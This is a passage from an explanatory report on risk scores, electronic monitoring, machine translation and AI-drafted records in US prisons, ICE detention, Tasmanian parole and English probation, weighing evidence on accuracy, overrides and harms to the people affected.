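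Michigan's assault figures allow a rough estimate of what the most useful of these would achieve. CBS News reports 355 assaults on prison employees and 527 on prisoners in 2025, both higher than the year before. The state holds about 32,000 people, so even if a different person committed each of the 882 assaults, fewer than 3% of prisoners attacked anyone that year. Suppose the old system put 3,200 people in its highest-risk group, including half of the attackers, or 441. A tool that identified 30% more would include 573 in a group of the same size. Staff would watch another 132 violent people more closely, which could prevent serious injuries. But 82% of the group would still be people who didn't assault anyone, and they would lose freedom and classes too.

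Higher security may also cause harm. In the late 1990s, California randomly assigned 561 men whose scores qualified them for Level III, a fairly secure setting, to either Level III or the much more open Level I. Scott Camp and Gerald Gaes (2005) found that the two groups were about equally likely to misbehave in prison. In a follow-up, Gaes and Camp (2009) found that the men in Level III returned to prison at a 31% higher rate than those in Level I. The results may not apply to the most violent prisoners or to Michigan today, but the department shouldn't assume that placing someone at too high a level is harmless.

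The department says it will test the tool's performance before considering wider use. The test will be hard to interpret if the tool also determines where people live. When a man with a high score moves to Level V and attacks nobody, the score may have been wrong, or the extra security may have stopped him. Running the tool for a year without using its scores to move anyone would show how well it predicts violence. The department would have to compare similar prisons with and without the tool to learn whether it reduces violence.

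The number of available beds could also affect prisoners' security levels. Michigan is adding 870 high-security beds, according to the Michigan Department of Corrections' *MDOC Adding Hundreds of New High-Security Beds to Increase Prison Safety* (2026), and the officers' union has pressed the state to keep violent prisoners out of lower-security units. With more beds to fill, officials could lower the cut-off for Level IV even if no prisoner had become more dangerous.

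The announcement doesn't mention overrides. State rules as they stood in 2024 suggest that staff should have the final say. Michigan Administrative Code's *Security classification* defines classification as a determination "based on the experience of correctional administrators" and provides for grievances. Under existing Michigan Department of Corrections policy, staff fill in a screening form to determine the level, and a committee usually starts any transfer. Other states have explicit rules for overriding a score. The Utah Department of Corrections requires a written justification. The North Carolina Department of Public Safety lists reasons that include health, threats and time left to serve, then adds "any other reason" that makes the scored level unsuitable, which lets staff override sound scores as well as faulty ones.

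A wrong classification can also affect parole. Hakim Crampton of Citizens for Prison Reform, a Michigan advocacy group, told Daily Press about a young man who didn't get parole because the prison had classified him as a gang member. A later review found that he had left the gang years earlier. He then joined a programme and went home. A system that updates continuously might have caught the error sooner if someone had recorded his leaving the gang.

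### ICE's Risk Classification Assessment

ICE introduced its Risk Classification Assessment nationally in 2013. After an arrest, officers enter information about the person's criminal record, history of missed hearings, family, time in the country and any special vulnerability, such as a serious illness. The software rates the person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high. At first it could recommend release without bond, release on bond, detention without bond, or a decision by a supervisor.

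In 2015 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general concluded that the tool took too much time and wasn't effective at determining whom to release. ICE then removed the tool's bond recommendation in 2015 and its release recommendation in mid-2017, according to a 2020 lawsuit by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) and The Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation. After the second change, detention was the only outcome the software could recommend by itself. In the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, the plaintiffs also say that ICE changed the scoring in 2017 to rate long-standing residents as high risks.

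Federal judge Alvin Hellerstein, in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, set out what happened in ICE's New York office. The figures come from David Hausman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who analysed ICE's own records for the plaintiffs:

| Final decisions in New York | Released | Offered bond | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 16% | 13% | 71% |
| All cases, 6 June 2017 to September 2019 | under 2% | under 0.1% | 98% |
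| Low danger and low flight risk, earlier period | 40% | 7% | 53% |
| Low danger and low flight risk, later period | 3% | 1% | 96% |

Only 322 people arrested in the later period were rated low-risk, the group on which press coverage concentrated. If the office had treated them as it did before, about 150 would have been granted release or bond, rather than 12. Among everyone arrested in that period, the figure would have been nearly 2,000, rather than 113. Most of those who lost their chance of release therefore had at least one medium or high rating, and officers had previously considered such people case by case.

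ICE denied having a no-release policy. It said that officers still made individual decisions and that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved someone with a conviction or pending charge. It also pointed to a national rise in missed hearings. Hellerstein replied that none of this explained a sudden change around 2017. In March 2020 he ordered the office to stop applying stricter practices than it had used before June 2017. The order was preliminary, based on his finding that the plaintiffs were likely to win the case.

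The software change was probably not the only cause. Officers could always release someone against the recommendation, and a supervisor who wanted to detain everyone could have done so with the original tool. But NYCLU notes that since the change, officers have had to override the program manually to release anyone. Detention is now the default, and release takes extra effort and is identifiable as the officer's own decision.

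The two sides also disagreed about how often officers overrode the tool. The Intercept reported that the New York office had departed from the tool's recommendations less than 1% of the time since 2017, while ICE told the court that departures had increased. Even a low override rate wouldn't show that the tool assessed risk well, because it could recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor.

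NYCLU lawyer Amy Belsher told The Intercept that ICE gave people a basic form saying it had decided to detain them, without their risk ratings or the tool's recommendation. The form given to the two named plaintiffs said they could ask an immigration judge to review the decision. Jose Velesaca waited 34 days between his arrest and his bond hearing. The judge denied him bond because of his drink-driving record, so a fair assessment might not have freed him either. But the lawsuit alleged that judges released about 40% of the people who got a full bond hearing, and those people had spent weeks or months in jail by then.

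The plaintiffs went back to court to enforce the court order, and in 2022 the parties reached a settlement that required individual decisions. According to the plaintiffs' lawyers, cited in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported*, the office released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025. This gave a detention rate of 99.8%, which implies about 500 cases. Joe Biden was president for almost all of that time, so the Trump administration isn't solely responsible for the practice.

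A judge has since ordered ICE to comply with the settlement, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. Officers must consider bond and remote monitoring in every case the settlement covers, document their assessment and give people a form explaining their rights. The court will extend its monitoring of ICE by a day for every day that the agency fails to comply.

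The tool probably matters less now than it did in 2020, because ICE now maintains that the law requires it to detain people who entered the country illegally, whatever their risk score. By ICE's account, Velesaca entered illegally, so the agency would presumably now treat his detention as mandatory. His fellow plaintiff, Abraham Uzategui, overstayed a visitor's visa. Someone in his position should still get an individual decision, which the tool could influence. ICE doesn't appear to have said publicly how officers use the tool today. If the Supreme Court rejects ICE's reading of the law, many more people will again depend on an officer's discretion and on what the software is set to recommend.

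### How often officials follow a score

Most research on how officials respond to scores concerns judges deciding bail or sentences. These judges don't follow recommendations automatically. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when deciding bail and made release without a cash payment the default for people with low or moderate scores. Megan Stevenson (2018) found that the law changed bail decisions considerably at first but only slightly increased the number of people released, and that judges gradually returned to their old habits over the next few years.

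Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the sentencing scores that Virginia's judges use. People with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, but the researchers found no clear drop in reoffending. Judges were often lenient with young defendants, whose scores were high mainly because of their age. The judges may have thought that a 19-year-old deserved another chance, which is a reasonable view but isn't part of any risk score. A researcher who measured only how well judges predicted crime would count this leniency as a mistake.

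When prison and probation staff override a score, they usually raise it. Stephen Wormith and colleagues (2012) found this pattern in Ontario, particularly for people convicted of sexual offences, and the overrides made the predictions less accurate. Thomas Cohen and colleagues (2016) found much the same among American federal probation officers, who overrode about one score in ten. Officers probably raise scores more often because they may be named in the newspaper if someone whose score they lowered commits a murder, whereas nobody will know they made a mistake if they raise the score of someone harmless.

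Overrides can also widen racial gaps. Alex Albright (2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to depart from a new lenient default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Judges in whiter counties also followed the default more readily. The same scoring method and default applied to everyone, so an audit of the software alone would have missed these differences.

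In 2021, the newspaper La Vanguardia reported that officials in Catalonia's prisons disagreed with RisCanvi, a tool that informs decisions on leave and parole, in only 3.2% of cases. That could be automation bias, or staff might agree with the tool because they supply many of the judgements that go into it. An agency could test which explanation is right by asking staff to record their own assessment before they see the score. It could also show them a few deliberately wrong scores, as long as someone corrected those scores before they affected a prisoner.

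Better evidence comes from comparing decisions made with and without a score. Richard Berk (2017) studied Pennsylvania's parole board after it began to receive machine-learning forecasts. The board released about as many people as before, but a somewhat different group, and rearrests appeared to fall. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether a judge saw a risk assessment before setting bail. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) found that seeing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Using data from the same trial, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) found that the algorithm's recommendations alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's. This conflicts with the study of bail judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in which most judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm. The two places used different tools and the studies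 measured mistakes differently, so an agency can't assume from either study that its own staff decide better or worse than its software.

### When a score becomes a rule

A binding rule treats people with the same score alike and prevents officers from raising scores out of caution or prejudice. If the formula is public, prisoners can also work out in advance where they stand. The main drawback is that the rule excludes everything the formula omits, such as Alexander's failing eyesight. Someone also has to choose the cut-off. In Louisiana, the legislature effectively chose it for thousands of people without considering them individually, using categories designed for assigning therapy.

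Giving a human the final say doesn't guarantee a decision better tailored to the individual. ICE told the court that its officers made the final decision, yet its New York office detained low-risk people at a higher rate than many automatic systems would. In Louisiana, some board members had treated a moderate score as disqualifying before any law required it. An agency can check for this by tracking how often staff depart from the score in each direction, what reasons they give and how those people fare afterwards.

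A rule that ties a decision to a score can also work in the person's favour. Kentucky has let court staff release many people with low scores and minor charges without waiting for a judge. The state limits this to less serious cases because someone released by mistake can go on to commit a crime. People with high scores lose nothing under such a rule, because they still see a judge, who can decide that the score is wrong.

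## Remote supervision after release

Release from custody usually comes with conditions, and a phone app or ankle tag can check some of them daily or even every minute. ICE's Intensive Supervision Appearance Program, which began as a pilot in 2004, is one of the largest systems of this kind. BI Incorporated runs it under contract. BI belongs to GEO Group, which also operates detention centres (Daly, 2026, *ICE steps up surveillance of immigrants with increased electronic monitoring*). In mid-2025, 84% of people in the programme used BI's phone app, SmartLINK (Biometric Update, *ICE’s expanding use of ankle monitors ignites surveillance, privacy concerns*).

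### From a missed check-in to an arrest

The SmartLINK app can send a notification at any time. The user then takes a selfie, which face recognition software compares with a stored photo, according to the Center for American Progress. Some people instead answer a call through the app, which checks their voice and records their location. The app can also record users' locations at preset times.

The face check compares photos the way the voice check on a caller's PIN compares recordings. The main risk for an honest user is again that the check will fail to match their face, perhaps because of poor light, a cracked lens or a new beard.

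Location alerts don't require AI. An ankle tag works out its position from satellite signals and sends it over the mobile network to a server, which checks whether the wearer is allowed to be there at that hour. The server can also raise an alert if the strap breaks, the battery runs low or the tag stops transmitting. Satellite signals bounce off tall buildings, so a wearer standing outside a forbidden zone can appear to be inside it.

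A person usually handles the alert. In ICE's programme this is often a BI case specialist, who can phone or visit. Marketplace's *The growing business of immigrant surveillance* (2023) describes a man whose ankle monitor ran out of battery, and a GEO case specialist rang him at 3 a.m. demanding to know where he was. An ICE officer can then impose stricter monitoring or arrest the person. ICE doesn't appear to have published how many missed check-ins lead to each of these steps.

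A parole officer can warn a person on parole, search their home or start the process of returning them to prison. California requires people on parole to accept searches without a warrant, and the US Supreme Court upheld this in 2006. In England and Wales, probation staff can ask for a person to be recalled to prison.

People can also be detained at a check-in even if they have never missed one. A federal court temporarily stopped officials from re-detaining certain immigrants at ICE appointments in two California counties, according to UCLA Law's *Federal Court Temporarily Halts ICE’s Unlawful Re-Detention Practice*. Such arrests give even people with perfect records a reason to skip their next appointment.

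### The switch to ankle monitors

On 9 June 2025, Dawnisha Helland, an acting assistant director at ICE, emailed staff instructions to move anyone who came to report and wasn't arrested to a GPS ankle monitor "whenever possible" and to make them report more often. The email also barred officers from releasing people on two common kinds of order without a tracking device, and assigned pregnant women wrist-worn devices, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE expands use of ankle monitors for immigrants in Alternatives to Detention*.

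ICE counted 53,192 people on ankle monitors on 11 July 2026, up from 20,012 in the first count of this administration, as Kocher (2026) reports in *Over 50,000 People Are on ICE Ankle Monitors*. They made up about 29% of everyone in Alternatives to Detention, compared with 13% in mid-2025. ICE's figures have been wrong before. In May 2023 they showed a jump to 183,000 ankle monitors within a week, which Prison Legal News found almost impossible to believe. But GEO's chief executive, George Zoley, gave investors a similar figure, 54,000, in August 2026, according to Scripps News' *The big and growing business of ICE ankle monitors*.

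The number of people in the programme peaked at about 375,000 in late 2022, when the Biden administration was using SmartLINK most heavily, and has been roughly flat since July 2023, according to Kocher's *Trump Administration Orders Massive Expansion of GPS Ankle Monitors for Immigrants*. GEO predicted in November 2025 that the number would rise from 181,000 to 465,000 within two years, according to Bloomberg Law's *GEO Group Sees Ankle Monitor Growth in Trump Immigration Push* (2025). Eight months later it was about 183,000.

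Monitoring costs about $4.20 a day, compared with $150 for detention, according to Biometric Update's *How GEO Group tech became a cornerstone of Trump’s immigration crackdown*. But people in the programme in August 2025 had been in it for more than 700 days on average, as Morrissey (2025) reports in *ICE Is Putting Ankle Monitors on People Who Show Up*. Monitoring someone for 700 days costs $2,940, about the same as 20 days in detention. If each participant would otherwise have either spent 45 days in detention, at $6,750, or been free without a monitor, the programme would have to keep at least 44% of participants out of detention to save money.

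Ankle monitors also cost more than the app. In 2023, Prison Legal News put BI's daily income at $2.74 for each monitor and 96 cents for each app user. At those rates, moving another 33,000 people from the app to monitors would bring BI about $21 million more a year. A lawyer for the people suing over Helland's instructions told Scripps News that this profit was the real reason for the policy. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, denied it and said that the monitors track people more accurately than the app. The monitors probably do, since they report locations all day, but that matters only if officers need to know where someone is between check-ins.

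### The Hurricane Score

ICE officers periodically review each case and can make supervision stricter or looser. In February 2019, ICE introduced the Hurricane Score to help them. It rates how likely people already in the programme are to abscond, from 1 (least likely) to 5 (most likely). DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* for 2025 describes it as a "quasi-binomial" model that ICE built itself and trained on the records of closed cases. This is a fairly simple statistical tool, closely related to the logistic regression behind many reoffending scores.

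An analyst or officer enters what ICE already knows about the person. According to a DHS letter reported by Fortune (2024), the inputs include the number of violations, the length of time in the programme and whether the person has a travel document. The inventory also lists age and sex. DHS doesn't appear to have published the weights, so it is unclear whether having a travel document raises or lowers the score.

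The level of monitoring is also an input to the score, as Mackler (2026) points out in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*. Someone on stricter supervision gets a higher score, which can justify keeping the supervision strict or tightening it further. The violation count could have a similar effect. If ICE records a failed selfie as a violation, a person with a bad phone will look more likely to abscond.

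DHS said the score doesn't decide who is detained, The Independent reported, and the inventory describes it as one factor among many, so in the terms used here it informs decisions. It can still affect detention indirectly, because stricter supervision creates more rules to break. In the inventory, DHS acknowledges that a wrong score could lead to requirements that are too strict or too lenient, and lists no way for an individual to appeal. DHS says it tested the model before using it, but does not appear to have published how many people with a score of 5 later absconded.

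It is unclear whether officers still use the score. DHS's 2025 inventory lists it as deployed, but Mackler called it "previously used" in August 2026. ICE may have dropped it in between. The score is also less useful under Helland's instructions, because officers who must tag people whenever possible have little need for a ranking of who most needs a tag.

### How small faults add up

Former GEO employees and ICE officials have described bugs in the check-in app, frequent smartwatch malfunctions and old servers that regularly crashed, according to Biometric Update. Kentrell Owens and colleagues (2022) examined 16 phone apps for monitoring people in the American criminal justice system and found similar complaints in reviews from users whose check-ins had failed to register.

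Ankle tags have a longer record of faults. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2013 that California had tested one company's tags and found cracked cases, batteries that died early and locations off by as much as three miles. Wisconsin Watch, a nonprofit newsroom, reported the same year that lost signals had sent people on GPS monitoring in Wisconsin back to jail. It found the problem continuing in 2018. Today's devices may be better, but neither ICE nor BI appears to have published a failure rate for SmartLINK or for the current monitors.

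Even a low rate would matter. In a hypothetical programme, faults in the phone, the network or the face match spoil a small share of check-ins, and each check-in is equally likely to fail. If that share is f, the chance of at least one failure in n check-ins is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ:

| Hypothetical share of check-ins that fail | Weekly for a year | Daily for a year | Daily for 700 days |
|---|---|---|---|
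| 0.1% | 5% | 31% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 23% | 84% | 97% |
| 1% | 41% | 97% | 99.9% |

If 100,000 people checked in daily, a 0.5% failure rate would produce 500 false alerts a day. If staff correctly dismissed 99% of them, about 1,800 a year would still lead to a warning or worse.

The failures would probably be concentrated among people with old phones or poor reception. The same 0.5% average could come from a tenth of the participants failing 5% of the time and the rest never failing. Each person in that tenth would miss about 18 check-ins a year, which a case specialist could easily mistake for evasion.

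Allowing a second attempt would cut the chance of a false alert in a year of daily check-ins from 84% to under 1%, if the two attempts failed independently. But a crashed server or a broken camera would spoil both attempts, so an operator should also check for an outage and call the person before recording a violation. Spens, Saini and colleagues report in *An Overview of the U.S. Immigration Surveillance Infrastructure* that some people have lost their jobs because of SmartLINK's unexpected check-ins during working hours. A retry window of several hours would help people who can't stop work to check in, such as cooks and roofers, as much as people with a bad connection.

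The devices can cause harm even when they work. In a 2021 survey from the Benjamin Cardozo School of Law, 90% of respondents said an ankle monitor had harmed their physical health and 20% reported electric shocks, according to The Nation's *ICE Is Subjecting a Record Number of Asylum Seekers to Electronic Monitoring*. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. Pierre Damas Bel, a 20-year-old Haitian, wrote that his monitor caused "a feeling of shame and humiliation", Scripps News reported. He died weeks later. His family says he died by suicide and partly blames the monitor.

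### Remote check-ins on parole and probation

England began a trial of remote video check-ins in four probation regions in autumn 2025. People under supervision record short videos on their phones, answering questions about their recent activities and behaviour, and AI confirms who they are. The Ministry of Justice said that a failed identity check or a worrying answer would trigger an immediate alert to probation staff, and that it might add location checks later. No results appear to be public.

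The trial resembles SmartLINK, except that the answers can also trigger an alert. Someone who has started drinking again has a reason to hide it in a video, but an officer in the same room might smell the alcohol. During a home visit, an officer might also notice a bruise on the person's partner. The videos would be more useful as extra contact between appointments than as a replacement for them.

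New York City tried a simpler kind of remote reporting two decades earlier, letting low-risk people on probation report to a kiosk that recognised them by hand shape and asked a few questions. James Wilson, Wendy Naro and James Austin (2007) found no rise in rearrests among them after the change, and officers had more time for higher-risk cases. The study compared different periods, so other changes in the city could have affected the result.

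Better evidence on reduced contact comes from Philadelphia, where Geoffrey Barnes and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned about 1,560 low-risk people to normal supervision or to far fewer appointments. The two groups were about equally likely to face new charges over the next year. If fewer meetings do no harm, the case for using an app to replace some of low-risk people's visits to the probation office is much stronger than the case for using it to check on them every day.

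### Does monitoring change what people do?

Jyoti Belur and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research on electronic monitoring and found no clear effect on reoffending overall. The results were better for people convicted of sexual offences and where monitoring replaced prison. In California, Stephen Gies and colleagues (2012) compared high-risk sex offenders on parole with and without GPS tags. Those with tags had fewer arrests, and their supervision cost about $36 a day, compared with $27 for ordinary supervision. The researchers matched the groups carefully, but the state hadn't assigned the tags at random.

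Roman Rivera (2023) used differences between judges to estimate how monitoring people awaiting trial in Cook County, Illinois, compares with releasing or detaining them. Compared with release, monitoring reduced missed court dates and low-level crime, but led to new cases against people for breaking the rules of their release. Compared with detention, it allowed more minor misconduct before trial but improved defendants' case outcomes and reduced the cost of their later crimes. Rivera concluded that monitoring was probably a reasonable substitute for jail, but might not prevent enough serious crime to justify its use on people who would otherwise go free.

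Good evidence on ICE's programme is much scarcer. GAO reported in 2014 that over 99% of people under the programme's fuller form of supervision attended their hearings while enrolled. The figure excludes people who had already absconded and dropped out, and there was no comparison group. According to Law360, the organisations suing ICE cite reports that people in the programme comply less than others. That comparison is also unreliable, because ICE may have put people in the programme because it expected them to abscond.

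Many immigrants attend their court hearings without a monitor. Ingrid Eagly and Steven Shafer (2020) found that 83% of immigrants outside detention attended all their hearings over an 11-year period, as did 96% of those with lawyers. ICE has cited a failure-to-appear rate of around 51% among people with final removal orders, according to Biometric Update. But judges can order someone's removal for missing a hearing, so that group will include many people who missed one.

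Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah (2020) found that text message reminders cut missed court dates by 21% among New Yorkers facing minor charges. Recipients don't have to send a selfie, and they aren't jailed if a message fails to arrive.

### Replacing custody or widening control

Electronic monitoring can replace custody. In Argentina, where chance largely determined which judge handled a case, Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky (2013) found that people who wore a tag instead of going to jail were 11 to 16 percentage points less likely to reoffend. A tag can make the wearer's ankle sore, but that is a minor harm compared with months in a cell.

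ICE's recent expansion of ankle monitoring doesn't appear to have replaced detention. From January 2025 to July 2026, the number of people in ICE detention rose from about 39,000 to 65,765, while the number on ankle monitors more than doubled. Detention might have risen further without the monitors. But the total number of people in the monitoring programme stayed flat, so many of the new monitors probably went to people who would previously have used the programme's app.

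ICE has also put monitors on people whom it had no evident plan to detain. In late July 2026 it summoned hundreds of Haitians in Ohio who had been living there under Temporary Protected Status, which shields people from deportation to dangerous countries. Many left the office wearing ankle monitors, Kocher reports. In another case, an immigration judge ordered a man's release on bond with no further conditions, but ICE then called him in and fitted a monitor, according to RFK Human Rights, one of the organisations suing the agency. Because the judge had already decided to release him, the monitor did not replace detention. He has to lie still for 30 to 50 minutes a day while it charges.

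A 2025 report by the Kaldor Centre for International Refugee Law and two other organisations argues that alternatives to detention have extended control well beyond detention centres, according to Biometric Update's *Digital detention expands under the guise of compassion, report says*. This fairly describes what has happened since Helland's email, but it describes earlier uses less well. An agency could limit the problem by offering monitors only to people it would otherwise detain and removing the monitors after a few months of compliance.

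The recent court order requires officers in ICE's New York office to consider remote monitoring before they detain anyone the settlement covers. If the office begins releasing people with monitors after years of detaining nearly everyone, the devices will be replacing custody in New York while they widen control in Ohio.

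## Language models that talk to detained people and write official records

On 15 June 2026, ICE published detention standards that let the contractors and jails holding its detainees use "machine learning-based translation or generative AI" for "non-critical communication" with them (quoted in Common Dreams, *ICE’s New Immigration Detention Center Guidelines Make Them Even More Dangerous*). A translation tool is supposed to convey what someone has said, but generative AI can also compose the answer. Probation officers already use language models to draft notes about the people they supervise. In Tasmania, AI appears to have invented court cases that a parole board relied on.

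### What ICE's 2026 standards allow

According to Hidalgo's *ICE Eliminates Detainee Protections to Help Private Contractor*, ICE defines non-critical communication as communication of moderate importance, urgency and significance. Its examples include basic intake and grievances, and an Associated Press story in Newsday also lists conversations in housing units. Facilities may also use AI to review and answer grievances in other languages if the grievances concern what the standards call "basic issues/concerns within detention".

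That limit is hard to apply. An officer who can't read Portuguese can't tell whether a grievance is about cold food or chest pain until it has been translated, and the standards let AI do the translation. If the software turns a description of chest pain into a complaint about a cold, the grievance will look basic, and nobody will have a reason to call a human translator.

Homer Venters, an expert on health care in custody, called the change alarming because grievances often contain urgent information, such as a report that a patient has been denied lifesaving care. He also said the standards don't make clear whether staff could use AI for health assessments. Detainees must have medical, dental and mental health screenings on arrival, according to Forum Together, so a question about medication might count as intake, a health assessment or both.

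ICE's earlier *National Detention Standards* (2025) required language help in all aspects of detention, which facilities could provide through bilingual staff or professional interpreters and translators, in person or by phone. Venters said the new text removes requirements for in-person and telephone interpreting. ICE replied that contractors must still provide interpretation and translation free of charge. Global Refuge criticises the standards overall but considers this requirement a small step in the right direction. However, free machine translation would also meet it.

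ICE said it wanted to "reduce the burden on our detention operators" and move towards the looser rules that the US Marshals Service uses for people awaiting federal trial. According to a letter to DHS from the Office of Rep. Jayapal (2026), the department confirmed that it had consulted GEO Group and CoreCivic, another private prison company. Its objections are mainly to changes concerning detainees' pay and local labour law. The letter doesn't mention AI, so it isn't evidence that the companies asked for the AI rule.

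There is a reasonable case for letting officers use translation software. Haddad, a former AI engineer in the federal government, wrote that at agencies in general, many documents go untranslated or end up in Google Translate. A detention officer who needs to speak to a K'iche' speaker at 3 a.m. may have no interpreter and is likely to rely on gestures or another detainee.

Relying on whoever speaks the language is also dangerous. Glenn Flores and colleagues (2012) studied emergency visits by Spanish-speaking families and found that 22% of the errors made by untrained interpreters could have affected the patient's care, compared with 12% for professionals and 20% when there was no interpreter. Translation software could therefore be an improvement for an officer who would otherwise have no professional interpreter. It would probably make communication worse if a facility cancelled its telephone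 interpreting contract and used the software instead, which the new standards seem to allow.

NPR's *Here's how the system to report problems in ICE detention has failed* (2026) reports that the grievance system is often detainees' only recourse, but that it barely operates and sometimes backfires on the people who use it. AI could at least help staff read complaints in languages they don't speak. It could also make this neglect harder to see, because a model might tell a detainee that the medical team has received his request when nobody has sent it, and the facility's records would show a prompt reply.

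### Accuracy in different languages

Breena Taira and colleagues (2021) tested Google Translate on hospital discharge instructions for emergency patients. It kept the meaning 94% of the time in Spanish, 67.5% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian. In one Armenian translation, advice to take ibuprofen for pain became advice to take an anti-tank missile.

Translation software has improved a great deal since then, so these percentages are probably too low for today's systems, but accuracy still varies by language. Ryan Brewster and colleagues (2024) found that Google Translate and ChatGPT translated children's discharge instructions into Spanish and Portuguese about as well as professionals, but did worse in Haitian Creole, which many ICE detainees speak. Less common languages tend to have lower success rates because developers have less text to train on, according to a US government guide, *Introduction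 to translation technology*.

Software may also not support a language at all. Futurism's *Language Barrier* describes complaints from translators that Google Translate didn't recognise Dari, which many Afghans speak. Google added Dari in 2024. Some of the Mayan languages that Guatemalan detainees speak have very little written text. Even when a language is listed in the menu, an officer can't tell from the listing how well the software handles it.

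Even in Spanish, the correct translation can depend on where the speaker comes from. Common Dreams reports a case described by volunteers at Respond Crisis Translation, which helps refugees. A woman seeking asylum because of domestic abuse called her father "mi jefe", a common expression in her country. The software translated it literally as "my boss", and officials denied her application. The volunteers may not know everything that went into the decision, but confusing a violent father with an employer could ruin a claim of domestic abuse.

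Speech adds another source of error, because the software first has to recognise the words. Suppose it recognises 95% of sentences correctly and translates 94% of those correctly. About 89% of sentences will then be correct after both steps. If the officer's question and the detainee's answer both go through the software, only about 80% of exchanges will be free of error. An operator can remove about half of these errors by having a professional translate and record the standard intake questions in advance.

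People who talk through machine translation often can't tell when it has made a mistake. Cristina Llop's research on legal help, described by Stanford Law School, found that machine translation lost details such as the nature of an abuse claim, and that users didn't realise staff had misunderstood them. Staff could then recommend the wrong legal step. A glossary of legal terms didn't solve the problem. The National Center for State Courts recommends that courts set clear limits on AI translation and have a person check the result, according to Thomson Reuters. Common Dreams reports that ICE's new standards don't require a human check.

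### Invented cases in Tasmania

In 2010 a jury convicted Susan Neill-Fraser of murdering her partner, Bob Chappell, who had disappeared from their yacht in Hobart. She was paroled in 2022 after 13 years in prison and has always said she is innocent. In late 2024 she asked her parole officer whether she could discuss her case publicly, according to Novaknown's *Court Invalidates Susan Neill-Fraser’s Parole Speech Ban Backed by Nonexistent Cases* (2026). The Parole Board of Tasmania responded that December by adding a new parole condition that barred her from telling the media she was innocent or wrongly convicted.

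The Human Rights Law Centre challenged the condition in court in April 2025. A month later the board replaced it with a broader one that also covered social media, podcasts and statements made through other people. A breach could have sent Neill-Fraser, now 72, back to prison for the seven years left on her sentence, according to SmarterArticles' *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (2026).

The board had relied on a "rationale document", prepared by its secretary, that cited court cases in support of the condition and gave examples of similar conditions elsewhere. According to The Queenslander's *Murderer’s ‘gag order’ lifted after AI error discovered* (2026), the court heard that the cases didn't exist and the examples were "AI hallucinations". Her lawyers raised this in August 2026, 16 months after the challenge began, and the board withdrew the condition that month. The state accepted that AI had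 probably invented the citations.

On 15 September the Supreme Court of Tasmania declared the condition invalid. Justice Stephen Estcourt found that the board had treated Neill-Fraser unfairly in reaching its decision, and that the condition was legally unreasonable and too uncertain. These findings don't depend only on the fake cases. The board had also justified the ban as a way to spare Chappell's family further distress, so it might have imposed the same condition without any AI. But the invented precedents made an unusual restriction look routine. The Point's *Fake AI-generated case law used to justify media ban on Sue Neill-Fraser* reports that her lawyer said the document "argued forcefully" for the condition.

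Checking the citations would probably have taken a few minutes, since Australia has a free online database of court decisions, but the board's members may have assumed that the secretary had done it. They may also have had little time. Novaknown reports that the board dealt with 724 matters at 31 meetings in 2024–25, or about 23 per meeting, which would leave about 16 minutes for each in a six-hour meeting. O'Connor (2026), in *Need For Transparent, Effective Guardrails to Ensure Justice is Not Denied*, asked whether budget cuts of $68 million would push the state's Justice Department to rely more on AI. Nobody has shown that workload caused this error, but members with so little time per matter are unlikely to check citations.

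After the hearing, the attorney-general, Guy Barnett, said the department would remind its employees to follow the existing policy on AI use. The department is also checking whether AI informed other parole decisions. The Tasmanian government has commissioned the consultancy KordaMentha to review the board, including any other instances of unreliable AI material (Carolino, 2026, *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance*). Under the terms of reference, the reviewer must not decide whether any individual broke a professional duty.

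Carolino also reports that the Supreme Court introduced guidelines on generative AI on 21 October. They apply to documents for court proceedings, so they wouldn't normally cover an internal parole board paper, and most such papers never reach a court. Neill-Fraser had a legal organisation willing to fight the condition for more than a year. Someone in her position without lawyers would probably have had to obey it until the sentence ended in 2032.

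### Software that drafts case notes

Probation officers in England and Wales have begun using Justice Transcribe, a tool that turns a recorded meeting into a transcript and a draft summary. The officer is supposed to correct the draft before it goes into the person's file. An officer who isn't typing can pay more attention to the person, which may be as valuable as the time the tool saves.

The Ministry of Justice reported in 2025 that early pilots of transcription software had halved the time officers spent on notes. Randomised trials in other fields have found much smaller savings. Paul Lukac and colleagues (2025) tested two products with 238 doctors in Los Angeles. One cut the time spent writing notes by about 10%, while the other made no clear difference. Ian Adams and colleagues (2024) found that police officers in New Hampshire didn't finish their reports any faster when software drafted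 them from body-camera audio. Probation interviews are long and mostly talk, so they may suit the technology better, but the ministry should test this by giving the tool to some randomly chosen officers before others.

It doesn't appear to have published an error rate for the notes. The closest good figures come from medicine. Elham Asgari and colleagues (2025) had doctors check almost 13,000 sentences in AI summaries of consultations. They found that 1.47% of the sentences contained something the consultation didn't support, and that the summaries omitted 3.45% of the relevant content. They rated 44% of the unsupported sentences as major errors, meaning they could have affected the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

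If probation notes had the same error rate, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one invented statement. A thousand such notes would contain about 441 invented statements. If officers caught 90% of them, about 44 would remain, including about 19 major ones. Newer models probably make fewer of these errors, and the researchers reduced them by changing the model's instructions. Officers taking notes by hand also forget and mishear things, so a fair comparison would require the error rate in ordinary notes, which hardly anyone measures.

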